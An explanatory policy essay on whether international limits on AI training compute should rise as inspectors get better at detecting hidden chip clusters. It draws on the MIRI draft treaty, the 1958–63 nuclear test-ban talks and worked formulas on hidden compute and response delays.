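# Tying limits on AI training to what monitoring can police

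## Training limits, monitoring and the proposed link between them

Training an AI model of the kind behind modern chatbots means adjusting a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the model performs well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Several groups want governments to set a training limit, a legal maximum on the compute used in any single training run. Most of these proposals are part of a wider plan to pause work on the most powerful systems. A limit can be enforced only as far as violations can be detected, and a company or a state could train in secret on undeclared chips. One way to end a pause gradually would therefore be to tie the limit to monitoring. The limit would start low and rise only when inspectors had proved that they could catch violations they would previously have missed.

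### Counting training compute

The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of fractional numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, and is usually expressed in terms of the H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres. One H100-equivalent is a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a round figure for what the chip delivers in low-precision arithmetic at about half its peak rate.

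Training compute is the number of chips, times their speed, times the duration of the run. Sixteen H100-equivalents perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 730 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips reach that total in under twelve days, and a hundred thousand in less than three hours. The same total can therefore come from a few chips over years or a huge data centre in an afternoon. This matters to inspectors, who can look for buildings and chips but cannot see the total number of operations from outside.

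### Why compute stands in for capability

Governments would like to limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Tests on the finished model come late and find only the dangers the testers thought to look for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) therefore defend compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk, because a developer has to assemble it in advance and anyone with access to the records can count it. The proxy has some empirical backing. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, current version March 2025) points to "scaling laws", the regular relationships between the computation put into a model and its capability.

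Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, large-scale training needs many physical machines, those machines are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to them, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The weak point is that the relation between compute and capability keeps shifting. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The danger level, meaning the training compute at which a run might produce an unacceptably dangerous model, is therefore both unknown and falling. Meanwhile, developers use more compute every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that compute for leading systems doubles about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over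 13 years.

Some laws already contain compute thresholds, but these trigger obligations rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A now defunct US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and cloud companies to report any cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal networking. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the existing regimes has an independent technical means of confirming that a developer reported its compute accurately, or reported the run at all. That may be tolerable when crossing a threshold only leads to paperwork, but it is much less so when crossing it is banned.

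### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, expects that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, contains a complete treaty in fifteen articles, with commentary. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other states would join.

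The treaty lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training unless its technical body grants an exception, for example for medical tools or self-driving cars. Models that predate the treaty have a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on any further training, since many already circulate freely and nobody can recall them.

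Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, to include fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer cannot shrink its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic, because the treaty takes the higher of two tallies.

A second set of provisions deals with chips. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Each state must submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A small unregistered cluster could easily cross the reporting threshold, since 16 H100s pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, but it would need to run continuously for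 two years to reach the ban. Registration is a legal duty, however, and does not prove that inspectors could find a hidden cluster of 17 chips.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level of strong models of the time, because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ban's threshold, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

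The treaty's thresholds may be wrong and will become outdated, so it includes a process for changing them. A Coalition Technical Body proposes new thresholds. Its director can impose one immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. To inform these decisions, the technical body may test any model trained within the limits to see how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁵ FLOP from about two years earlier. They would restrict research on algorithms for this reason, but still expect some progress.

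### Other published limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them are studies of method that set no limit and leave the number to whoever negotiates the treaty. These include *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The other four are the MIRI draft, the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

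| Proposal | Bans training above | Closer control begins at | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of older models) | 10²² FLOP: report and approval | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must register |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | None listed | None listed |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: reporting | Cap at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, reporting from 10¹⁸ |
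| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: licence | Cap at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence from 10¹⁷ |

The entries for Scher and colleagues match the treaty text, and those for Aguirre match his essay, which adds that the caps are "adjustable as appropriate". The row for Miotti and colleagues rests on Koopmanschap and Barten alone. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues calls for caution because their discussion of thresholds mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which is much weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may record what the group intended.

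The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, so people who agree that a ban is necessary still disagree widely about where to set it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that gap equals a little more than six years of progress.

### The rule

All four numbers are starting points, and each plan needs a way to decide when its number should change. Under the rule discussed here, the parties set a low training limit and agree in advance on a higher limit for each better level of monitoring performance. When a certification, meaning a formal finding on stated evidence, establishes that monitoring has reached one of those levels, the limit rises to the figure agreed for it. Without a new certification, the limit stays where it is.

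Monitoring could improve at any of several tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish checking that declared facilities follow the rules, preventing the diversion of newly made chips, and finding chips already hidden. The last is probably the easiest to express as a number, the smallest detectable cluster. This is the smallest undeclared group of chips that monitoring finds with a stated probability within a stated time.

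In an invented case, the parties estimate the danger level at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because the estimate may be badly wrong, they divide it by a safety factor of 10 and conclude that no model anywhere should receive more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can find undeclared clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, so a violator keeps just under 1,000 chips and runs them for a year, until a whistleblower or other evidence ends the project. That yields about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden compute. If the violator uses it to further train a model that someone had lawfully trained right up to the limit, the two amounts add up. The limit therefore cannot exceed 4 × 10²⁵ minus 3.2 × 10²⁵, or about 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

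Suppose the inspectors improve, and a certification confirms that they can find clusters of 100 chips. Hidden compute drops to about 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit can rise to 3.7 × 10²⁵, more than four times its old value. The limit rises only because the parties can set aside less of the permitted total for cheating, not because anyone has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is. The result also depends on the assumption that a violation lasts one year. If it lasted two years before anyone stopped it, detection at 1,000 chips would leave no room for lawful training.

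States would apply the rule to one another, and each would enforce the resulting limit on the companies in its territory. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the technical body would be the obvious choice to maintain the formula, and the Executive Council would approve each step. Auditors would take part in the certification, since the people who run the monitoring should not be the only judges of how well it works. A single country could also adopt a domestic version, though it would not bind anyone abroad. That version might build on a reporting system described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in which developers notify their government before a large training run and the companies that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access.

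The limit governs how much training a developer may do, so a lawful run can still produce a harmful model, for instance because the developer chose dangerous data or found a much better algorithm. Certification shows that cheating would probably be caught, but it gives no assurance about the models of developers who obey. Scher and colleagues set a quite different test for lifting their ban: years of demonstrated success in making AI systems do what people intend, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A monitoring rule cannot replace that test. Even in the hypothetical case above, someone had to estimate the danger level first, and perfect monitoring would only have allowed the parties to train right up to it.

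No published agreement or proposal appears to make the training limit depend explicitly on certified monitoring, though the literature is scattered and may contain one. Authors who explain how a limit should change mostly base the change on the models themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, would revise the limit when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed.

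The provision closest to the rule is one on chip factories in the MIRI draft. Production must stop at any plant where tracking is not feasible, and it may resume once the technical body declares that acceptable monitoring is in place. A formal finding about monitoring therefore lifts a ban, but the ban is on making chips, not on training AI, and it is lifted all at once instead of in steps.

Scher and colleagues come close to the rule again when they discuss how to phase in the register. States might declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, which "might better track international verification capacity". They compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other states had trouble detecting them. In both examples, the law's scope depends on what can be detected, but better detection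 lets the law forbid more, which is the opposite of the rule's effect.

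## Whether better monitoring should raise or lower the limit

Better detection was a reason to ban more nuclear tests, so anyone who would respond to better monitoring of AI training by allowing larger runs has to explain why AI should be treated differently.

### Two opposite rules

Some treaty drafters would forbid only what inspectors can catch, because they fear that a ban nobody can check will bind honest states and leave cheats free. Better detection lets their ban cover smaller tests or training runs, which lowers the limit. Other drafters start from a ban and would permit only what inspectors can police, because they fear that lawful activity will assist something worse. Better monitoring raises their limit, since they allow more activity once inspectors can prevent such assistance.

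The invented case in the previous section shows how much the two rules differ. The parties wanted no model to receive more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they assumed that a violator could run a cluster undetected for one year. If they forbid only what inspectors can catch, the lowest limit they can enforce is the compute that cluster could supply in a year, since a state could secretly break any lower limit. If they permit only what inspectors can police, the limit is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP minus that hidden compute.

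| Smallest detectable cluster (H100-equivalents) | Limit if the parties forbid only what inspectors can catch | Limit if the parties permit only what inspectors can police |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 500 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If inspectors can detect only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, the policing rule produces a ban they could not fully enforce, because a hidden cluster could train a model with four times the lawful compute. If they can detect clusters of 100 chips, the rule permits runs about twelve times larger than the smallest run they could catch. Which column makes sense depends on how much harm a single undetected violation would do, a question on which the nuclear negotiators had a definite view.

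### The test-ban negotiations of 1958–63

In July 1958, American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva to determine whether instruments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They expected little trouble detecting tests in the air or the sea. Deep underground tests were harder to identify because the only signal that reaches a distant station is a seismic wave much like an earthquake's.

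*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), which recounts the dispute over a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the experts had very little evidence. Only one underground explosion had been fully contained, a 1.7-kiloton American test named RAINIER. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. The conference chose a British design with 160 to 170 land stations, which its author believed would identify 90% of events at five kilotons and above. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower announced that effective supervision of a ban was technically possible (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1958).

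That confidence lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States ran a series of underground tests in Nevada. Only two of the eight explosions produced good enough seismic data, but the new data suggested that earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion were perhaps ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the planned network would reach its 90% mark at about 20 kilotons instead of five. The Soviet side refused to consider the results, saying the Americans had used different seismometers from those specified in Geneva. In the same months Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out that a bomb in a large enough cavity would produce a much weaker signal.

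Eisenhower responded by narrowing the proposed ban to tests that instruments could detect. In his April 1959 *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (Eisenhower, 1959), he suggested first stopping atmospheric tests up to a height of 50 kilometres and leaving underground tests until the two sides had solved the problems of control. Khrushchev refused. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed also banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1960), Eisenhower described the aim as ending tests in all environments that could "now be effectively controlled", with joint research to extend the ban to the others.

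In a draft instruction to the negotiators, included in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), officials wanted the treaty itself to provide for a lower threshold as detection improved. The British had suggested that the parties also refrain from tests below the threshold for a limited period. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, declined in a letter included in the State Department's *Telegram 5562 to London* (1960). He argued that the Soviets could test below it, confident that the signals would be too weak to permit an inspection, while the United States kept its word.

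The magnitude 4.75 limit was a compromise based only partly on seismology. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the following estimates, which George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, gave to a meeting of senior officials.

| Threshold (seismic magnitude) | Equivalent explosion, in kilotons | Soviet earthquakes above the threshold | Earthquakes left unidentified, with stations only in the USSR and the US |
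|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 43 | 59 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 | 105 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 | 185 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 | 335 | 300 |

A lower threshold would have required many more inspections to deter cheating, and a higher one would have weakened the case for putting a large monitoring network on Soviet territory. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, preferred magnitude 5 but could accept 4.75. He also asked whether the military's need for "elbow room" for its own tests was a legitimate consideration. His commission later recommended deleting the words "or eliminating" from the draft instruction, which spoke of lowering or eliminating the threshold.

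In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold on condition that both sides also refrain from smaller tests, but it did not agree to a quota of inspections, and the talks stalled. Meanwhile, American research reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the threshold from 100 a year to about 40 by mid-1962. The United States then removed the threshold from its proposals, so that the ban would cover all tests, and asked for fewer inspections. To that extent better monitoring did produce a stricter offer. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, by early 1963 the gap had narrowed to seven inspections a year sought by the United States and three offered by the Soviet Union. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would tolerate, and neither figure came from a seismologist. They did not agree, and the treaty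 of July 1963 left underground tests out.

If the ban had covered whatever inspectors could detect, it would then have extended to underground tests as detection improved. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales find, seismologists had the capability that the United States had wanted in 1963, but states did not extend the ban. More than 1,500 underground tests took place over three decades. A 1974 treaty capped them at 150 kilotons, and states completed the text of a comprehensive ban only in 1996. Unlike the 1960 draft, the 1963 treaty had no clause tying the threshold to detection, and by then powerful institutions wanted to go on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty.

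Some of the pessimism about monitoring was also mistaken. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The true number turned out to be about zero. Because the Americans would forbid only what inspectors could catch, underestimating inspectors helped keep testing legal. Under the rule for training limits, the same mistake would keep the limit too low, and the dangerous mistake would be to overestimate inspectors.

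The Americans could accept undetected small nuclear tests because one such test would have changed little. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, used this reasoning to defend an inspection quota that covered only a fraction of suspicious events. A real threat to security, he wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, would require a series of violations. By contrast, Scher and colleagues think nobody may be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right, a ban covering only the training runs that inspectors can detect would leave the rest legal, however dangerous they are. That is a good argument for setting the limit by danger, but it does not yet show that the limit should rise when monitoring improves.

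### MIRI's reasons for its thresholds

MIRI has published its reasons for setting its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and ease of monitoring ranks low among them. Its stated aim is to give the world the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Scaling laws are little help in working out how much compute would cross that line, because they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving fast. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to train a more capable model. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It still calls the 10²⁴ limit a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods that exist before the agreement.

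MIRI observes that wanting practical enforcement "generally points toward having higher thresholds". A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. The 1960 proposal rested on the same reasoning, that a ban should be looser where detection is poor. MIRI gave this reasoning little weight, and concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

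MIRI's remark is compatible with the rule that poor monitoring calls for a lower training limit, because the two concern different quantities. MIRI is describing the smallest run that a ban could reach in practice. The rule concerns the largest run the parties can allow while leaving room for what they cannot detect. In the invented case, with detection at 1,000 chips, the first quantity is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second is 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

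A commenter on MIRI's post argued that if someone could build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 performs in about 27 hours, no government could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on one. That seems right, and compute limits would then be useless at any level of monitoring. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms partly to keep the world from reaching that point.

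### The objection from separate projects

Suppose a company trains a model in a declared data centre under inspection, while a hidden project elsewhere trains its own from scratch. If inspectors learn to find clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000, the hidden project has to shrink or stop, but the company's model is as dangerous as before. A lawful run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that was too risky last year is still too risky, and the parties never had a reason to forbid a safe one.

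On this view, the subtraction in the invented case is an error. The parties should have compared each project separately with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would have been under that threshold, at 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lawful limit could have been 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the start.

One could argue that better monitoring justifies a higher limit if the parties accept a certain total risk. A smaller risk from cheating would then leave room for a larger risk from lawful runs. This argument is coherent, but it gives up the safety gained from inspections to allow bigger models. It also requires an estimate of how dangerous those models are, which inspectors who look for chips cannot provide. Supporters of tying the limit to monitoring have to show that lawful runs and violations are connected, or that monitoring matters to lawful runs for some other reason.

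### Hidden compute added to a lawful run

The invented case already assumes one such connection, since its violator secretly trains a finished lawful model further. Anyone can do this with a published model, but if the developer keeps the model private, the plausible violators are the developer, its government and anyone who steals it. A treaty between rival states has to take violations by governments seriously, because each government may have access to its own companies' models. The argument is therefore strong for published models and for state-backed violations, and weak for a small independent group with no access to a good model to start from.

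Adding the lawful and hidden compute together is also a simplification, because a FLOP spent on further training doesn't necessarily have the same effect as one spent on the original run. Scher and colleagues warn that a future innovation could make fine-tuning much more effective, in which case a small hidden cluster would be more dangerous than the sum implies.

Even where the argument holds, finding still smaller clusters adds almost nothing to the limit once hidden compute is small. In the invented case, improving detection from clusters of 1,000 chips to clusters of 100 raises the limit by 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and improving it further to clusters of 10 chips raises the limit by less than 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

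### Overruns at declared sites

A violator may not need to hide any chips, because the operator of a large declared cluster can keep training past the limit. The amount of training it completes before someone stops it depends on the size of the cluster and the response delay, which is the time from the start of the violation until someone has detected and ended it.

A declared site of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. With the same ceiling of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and leaving aside hidden clusters, the parties can set the limit at about 3.1 × 10²⁵ if they respond within one day. If responding takes three days, they have to lower it to 1.4 × 10²⁵. If it takes five days, the site could start a run from zero and pass the ceiling before they respond.

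This is a sound reason to tie the limit to monitoring, because the extra training continues the lawful run itself. However, the monitoring has to become faster, since finding smaller hidden clusters does not shorten the delay at a known site. Inspectors also cannot remove all of the delay, because part of it is the time governments take to decide what to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on sanctions and, ultimately, on action to disrupt the project. They discuss the objection that a country with large stocks of chips could break out too quickly for others to respond, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning to keep existing AI services running.

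The parties could also limit overruns by capping computing speed, as Aguirre proposes and as Miotti and colleagues do too. A site with one tenth the computing speed takes ten times as long to overrun by the same amount. With such a cap, monitoring matters less, so there is less reason to tie the training limit to it.

### Leaks and copying

Larger lawful runs may also make hidden ones easier, even when no one steals a model. Developers learn from each run which methods and data work, and that knowledge spreads through publications and people who change jobs. A hidden project can then reach a dangerous capability with less compute, so inspectors have to find smaller clusters to stop it.

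Advances in lawful models can reduce what a secret project needs. Better monitoring would let the parties tolerate some of this reduction, so a higher limit depends on better monitoring. Nobody seems to have measured how large the reduction is, though, so the parties could not derive a specific limit from this argument. They could also weaken the effect directly. The MIRI draft, for example, allows only approved techniques in monitored runs, which would keep a larger run from producing many new ones.

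Scher and colleagues point out that if compute requirements fall threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must be able to find also has to fall threefold a year to keep the same assurance about capabilities. Improving detection from 1,000 chips to 100 would then offset roughly two years of falling requirements. If inspectors took two years to achieve that, the parties would have earned no increase in the limit. Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

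Raising the limit could even undo the improvement in monitoring that justified it. MIRI worries that if many people had models that can do AI research themselves, inspectors would find it harder to verify restrictions on research. The parties would therefore have to judge whether monitoring would still be adequate once the more capable models were in use.

### Rivals who need to see each other's runs

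Monitoring may also reassure rival governments. A government that learns of a rival's very large training run may fear that it is about to fall decisively behind and may respond by racing. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they think this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. Reliable inspection would let each side accept larger runs by the other.

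The article in War on the Rocks develops a version of this bargain. The two countries would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and a joint secretariat would check tamper-evident records of how the chips had been used. Neither side would have to stop training, but each would be warned of what the other was doing. This is less than a cap would provide, but it would make surprises less damaging.

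This reply explains why governments might refuse a higher limit without good monitoring, and the test-ban talks show that such refusals happen. It does little to show whether the larger runs are safe, since having two governments watch a model's training does not make the model less dangerous. It also works only if both sides value warning. As the article acknowledges, a country that expects a lasting monopoly from being first would lose by declaring its runs.

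Better monitoring can also make agreement harder. Records detailed enough to prove compliance may reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips or how a company organises its research, and an adversary can store them to analyse later with better tools. Soviet negotiators raised the same difficulty about on-site inspections, which they saw as an opportunity for espionage. Fewer states might therefore accept an inspection method that finds more violations, and only monitoring that the parties have agreed to can support a higher limit.

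### What a higher limit needs besides monitoring

In each of these situations, poor monitoring is a reason to keep the limit low, and better monitoring removes that reason. Better monitoring can therefore be necessary for raising the limit, but it is not sufficient, because the larger models might still be unsafe.

A drafter could express this by calculating two ceilings and applying the lower one. The first would be the largest run that the evidence about AI systems supports, and the second would be the largest run that the parties can allow given hidden compute and response delays. Better monitoring raises only the second. Suppose that, in the invented case, tests on a lawful model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reveal abilities that nobody expected below 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties would have to lower their estimate of the danger level, and a new certificate for the inspectors would not entitle anyone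 to a larger run.

Monitoring hidden clusters is not always necessary either. If a lawful model could never leave its developer's control and its methods never spread, a secret project would gain nothing from it, and the parties could set the two ceilings independently. No government can guarantee this today, so a treaty that assumed it would be reckless.

The same treaty can follow both of these seemingly opposed rules because it sets more than one threshold. The sizes at which a cluster must register and a run needs approval mark where supervision begins. It makes sense to lower those as detection improves, as the Americans meant to lower the seismic threshold. The training limit marks where supervised training must stop, and better monitoring may allow it to rise. Scher and colleagues apply a similar idea to chip use, expecting that finer control built into the hardware would permit more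 safe uses with fewer inspections. If inspectors could find clusters of 100 chips instead of 1,000, that might justify supervising smaller runs and, if the evidence on safety allowed it, permitting larger ones.

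## Calculating the highest limit that monitoring supports

Suppose the parties estimate the danger level, D, at 10²⁶ FLOP and choose a safety factor, s, of 10. They then calculate the ceiling that depends on monitoring, starting from a budget of D/s = 10²⁵ FLOP for any one model, which is a quarter of the budget in the earlier example. These numbers and the cluster sizes and delays below are invented for illustration, like those in the earlier example.

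One H100-equivalent performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the budget equals about 116,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would use up the budget in 116 days, and a hundred chips in a little over three years. Most of the results below come from comparing a violator's chip-days with the 116,000 in the budget.

### Hidden training on top of a lawful model

The first condition deals with violators who secretly train a lawful model further, a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models, had already raised. To keep the total within the budget, the parties can require that

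C + U ≤ D/s

where C is the training limit and U is hidden compute. As in the earlier case, the violator keeps its cluster just below the smallest detectable size, but the project now ends after 180 days instead of a year.

| Smallest detectable cluster (H100-equivalents) | Hidden compute in 180 days | Highest training limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
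| 16 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If monitoring detects a hidden project only once it has 1,000 chips, the project can exceed the budget without help from a lawful model, so even a complete ban on lawful training would not keep every model within the budget. The parties would have to improve monitoring first, or accept a smaller safety factor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, far more than 1,000.

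Improving detection from 1,000 chips to 100 raises the limit from zero to 84% of the budget. Improving it further to 16 chips, the size below which the MIRI draft would not require registration, raises the limit by only another 16%, because the limit cannot exceed the budget, however good the monitoring is.

A drafter can also start with a limit and work out what monitoring it needs. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, would require inspectors to find clusters of about 580 chips. A limit of 5 × 10²⁴ would require them to find clusters of about 320, and a limit of 9 × 10²⁴, clusters of about 64. Near the top of this range, the parties would need much better inspections to allow a slightly larger run.

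The small value of the second improvement, from detection at 100 chips to detection at 16, depends on two assumptions, and neither is very safe. The first is that a hidden project reliably ends within 180 days. If 180 days is only the average, and a project has the same chance of ending on each day that it survives, one project in twenty will last more than 539 days. Parties who wanted to allow for that case would have to lower the limit to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with detection at 100 chips, and to 9.3 × 10²⁴ with detection at 16. The second improvement would then raise the limit by 73% instead of 16%.

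The calculation also still assumes that hidden and lawful FLOP contribute equally to capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind modern chatbots, by itself cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If a hidden project found a comparable improvement and used it for further training, 100 chips would be as effective as 720. No lawful limit would then satisfy the condition, but if monitoring could detect clusters of 16 chips, the parties could still allow 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finding very small clusters is therefore more useful for protecting against such a surprise than for raising the limit.

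### Overruns at a declared site

The second condition concerns an operator that trains past the limit at a site inspectors already know about. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that developers tend to plan the compute for a run carefully, for technical and financial reasons. A large overrun would therefore probably be deliberate, and the operator might resist attempts to stop it. The parties have to leave room for everything the site can do in the meantime:

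C ≤ D/s − (daily output of the cluster × response delay in days)

Here, a cluster means all the declared chips that can work on the same run, even if they are in different buildings. The table gives the highest limit for four cluster sizes.

| Declared cluster (H100-equivalents) | 14-day delay | 5-day delay | 1-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | None | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
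| 100,000 | None | None | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | None | None | None |

A cluster of a million chips can start from zero and exceed the whole budget in under three hours, before anyone reacts. No realistic improvement in response time would prevent this, and neither would lowering the training limit, so the parties have to limit the size of the cluster. If they want to permit runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they have about 58,000 chip-days left for overruns. That allows a cluster of 58,000 chips if they can respond within a day, 11,600 if they need five days, and about 4,100 if they need two weeks.

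Aguirre's cap on computing speed equals 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the one proposed by Miotti and colleagues equals 10,000. Both plans ban training at 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's cap would take 116 days to reach that limit, and one at the cap of Miotti and colleagues would take a little over three years, which is plenty of warning. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the same clusters would reach it in 28 hours and 12 days. The cap on computing speed therefore has to come down with the training limit to keep giving enough warning.

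Published work offers little help in choosing the response delay. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. They do point out that a single switch can cut power to the chips in a controlled facility, and they treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes supervision of declared sites reliable. If international inspectors control that switch, the delay might be a matter of hours. But a government that has decided to break the treaty can remove the inspectors, and the delay is then the time other governments take to agree on a response and carry it out. Two weeks would be quick. For a company acting against its government's wishes, a day or two seems plausible, so the parties might reasonably use different delays for the two cases and apply the longer one wherever they suspect a government is involved.

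### What hidden projects learn from lawful runs

The third condition covers a hidden project that never obtains a lawful model but learns from lawful developers, and so needs less compute as their runs grow. The parties could describe this with a simple curve:

compute the hidden project needs = D × (C₀ / C)ᵃ

C₀ is the training limit for which the parties made their estimate of the danger level. The exponent a measures how strongly lawful progress helps the hidden project. If a is 1, a tenfold rise in the lawful limit cuts the project's requirement tenfold. If a is 0.5 the same rise cuts the requirement only about threefold, and if a is 2 it cuts it a hundredfold. The parties want hidden compute to stay below this requirement divided by the safety factor, which gives

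C ≤ C₀ × (D / (s × U))^(1/a)

If hidden compute falls tenfold, the limit can therefore rise by a factor of 10^(1/a), which is 100 if a is 0.5, 10 if a is 1, and about 3 if a is 2. The following figures assume that C₀ is 10²⁴ FLOP and that a hidden project again lasts 180 days.

| Smallest detectable cluster | Highest limit if a = 0.5 | If a = 1 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 4.1 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²³ |
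| 100 chips | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 chips | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

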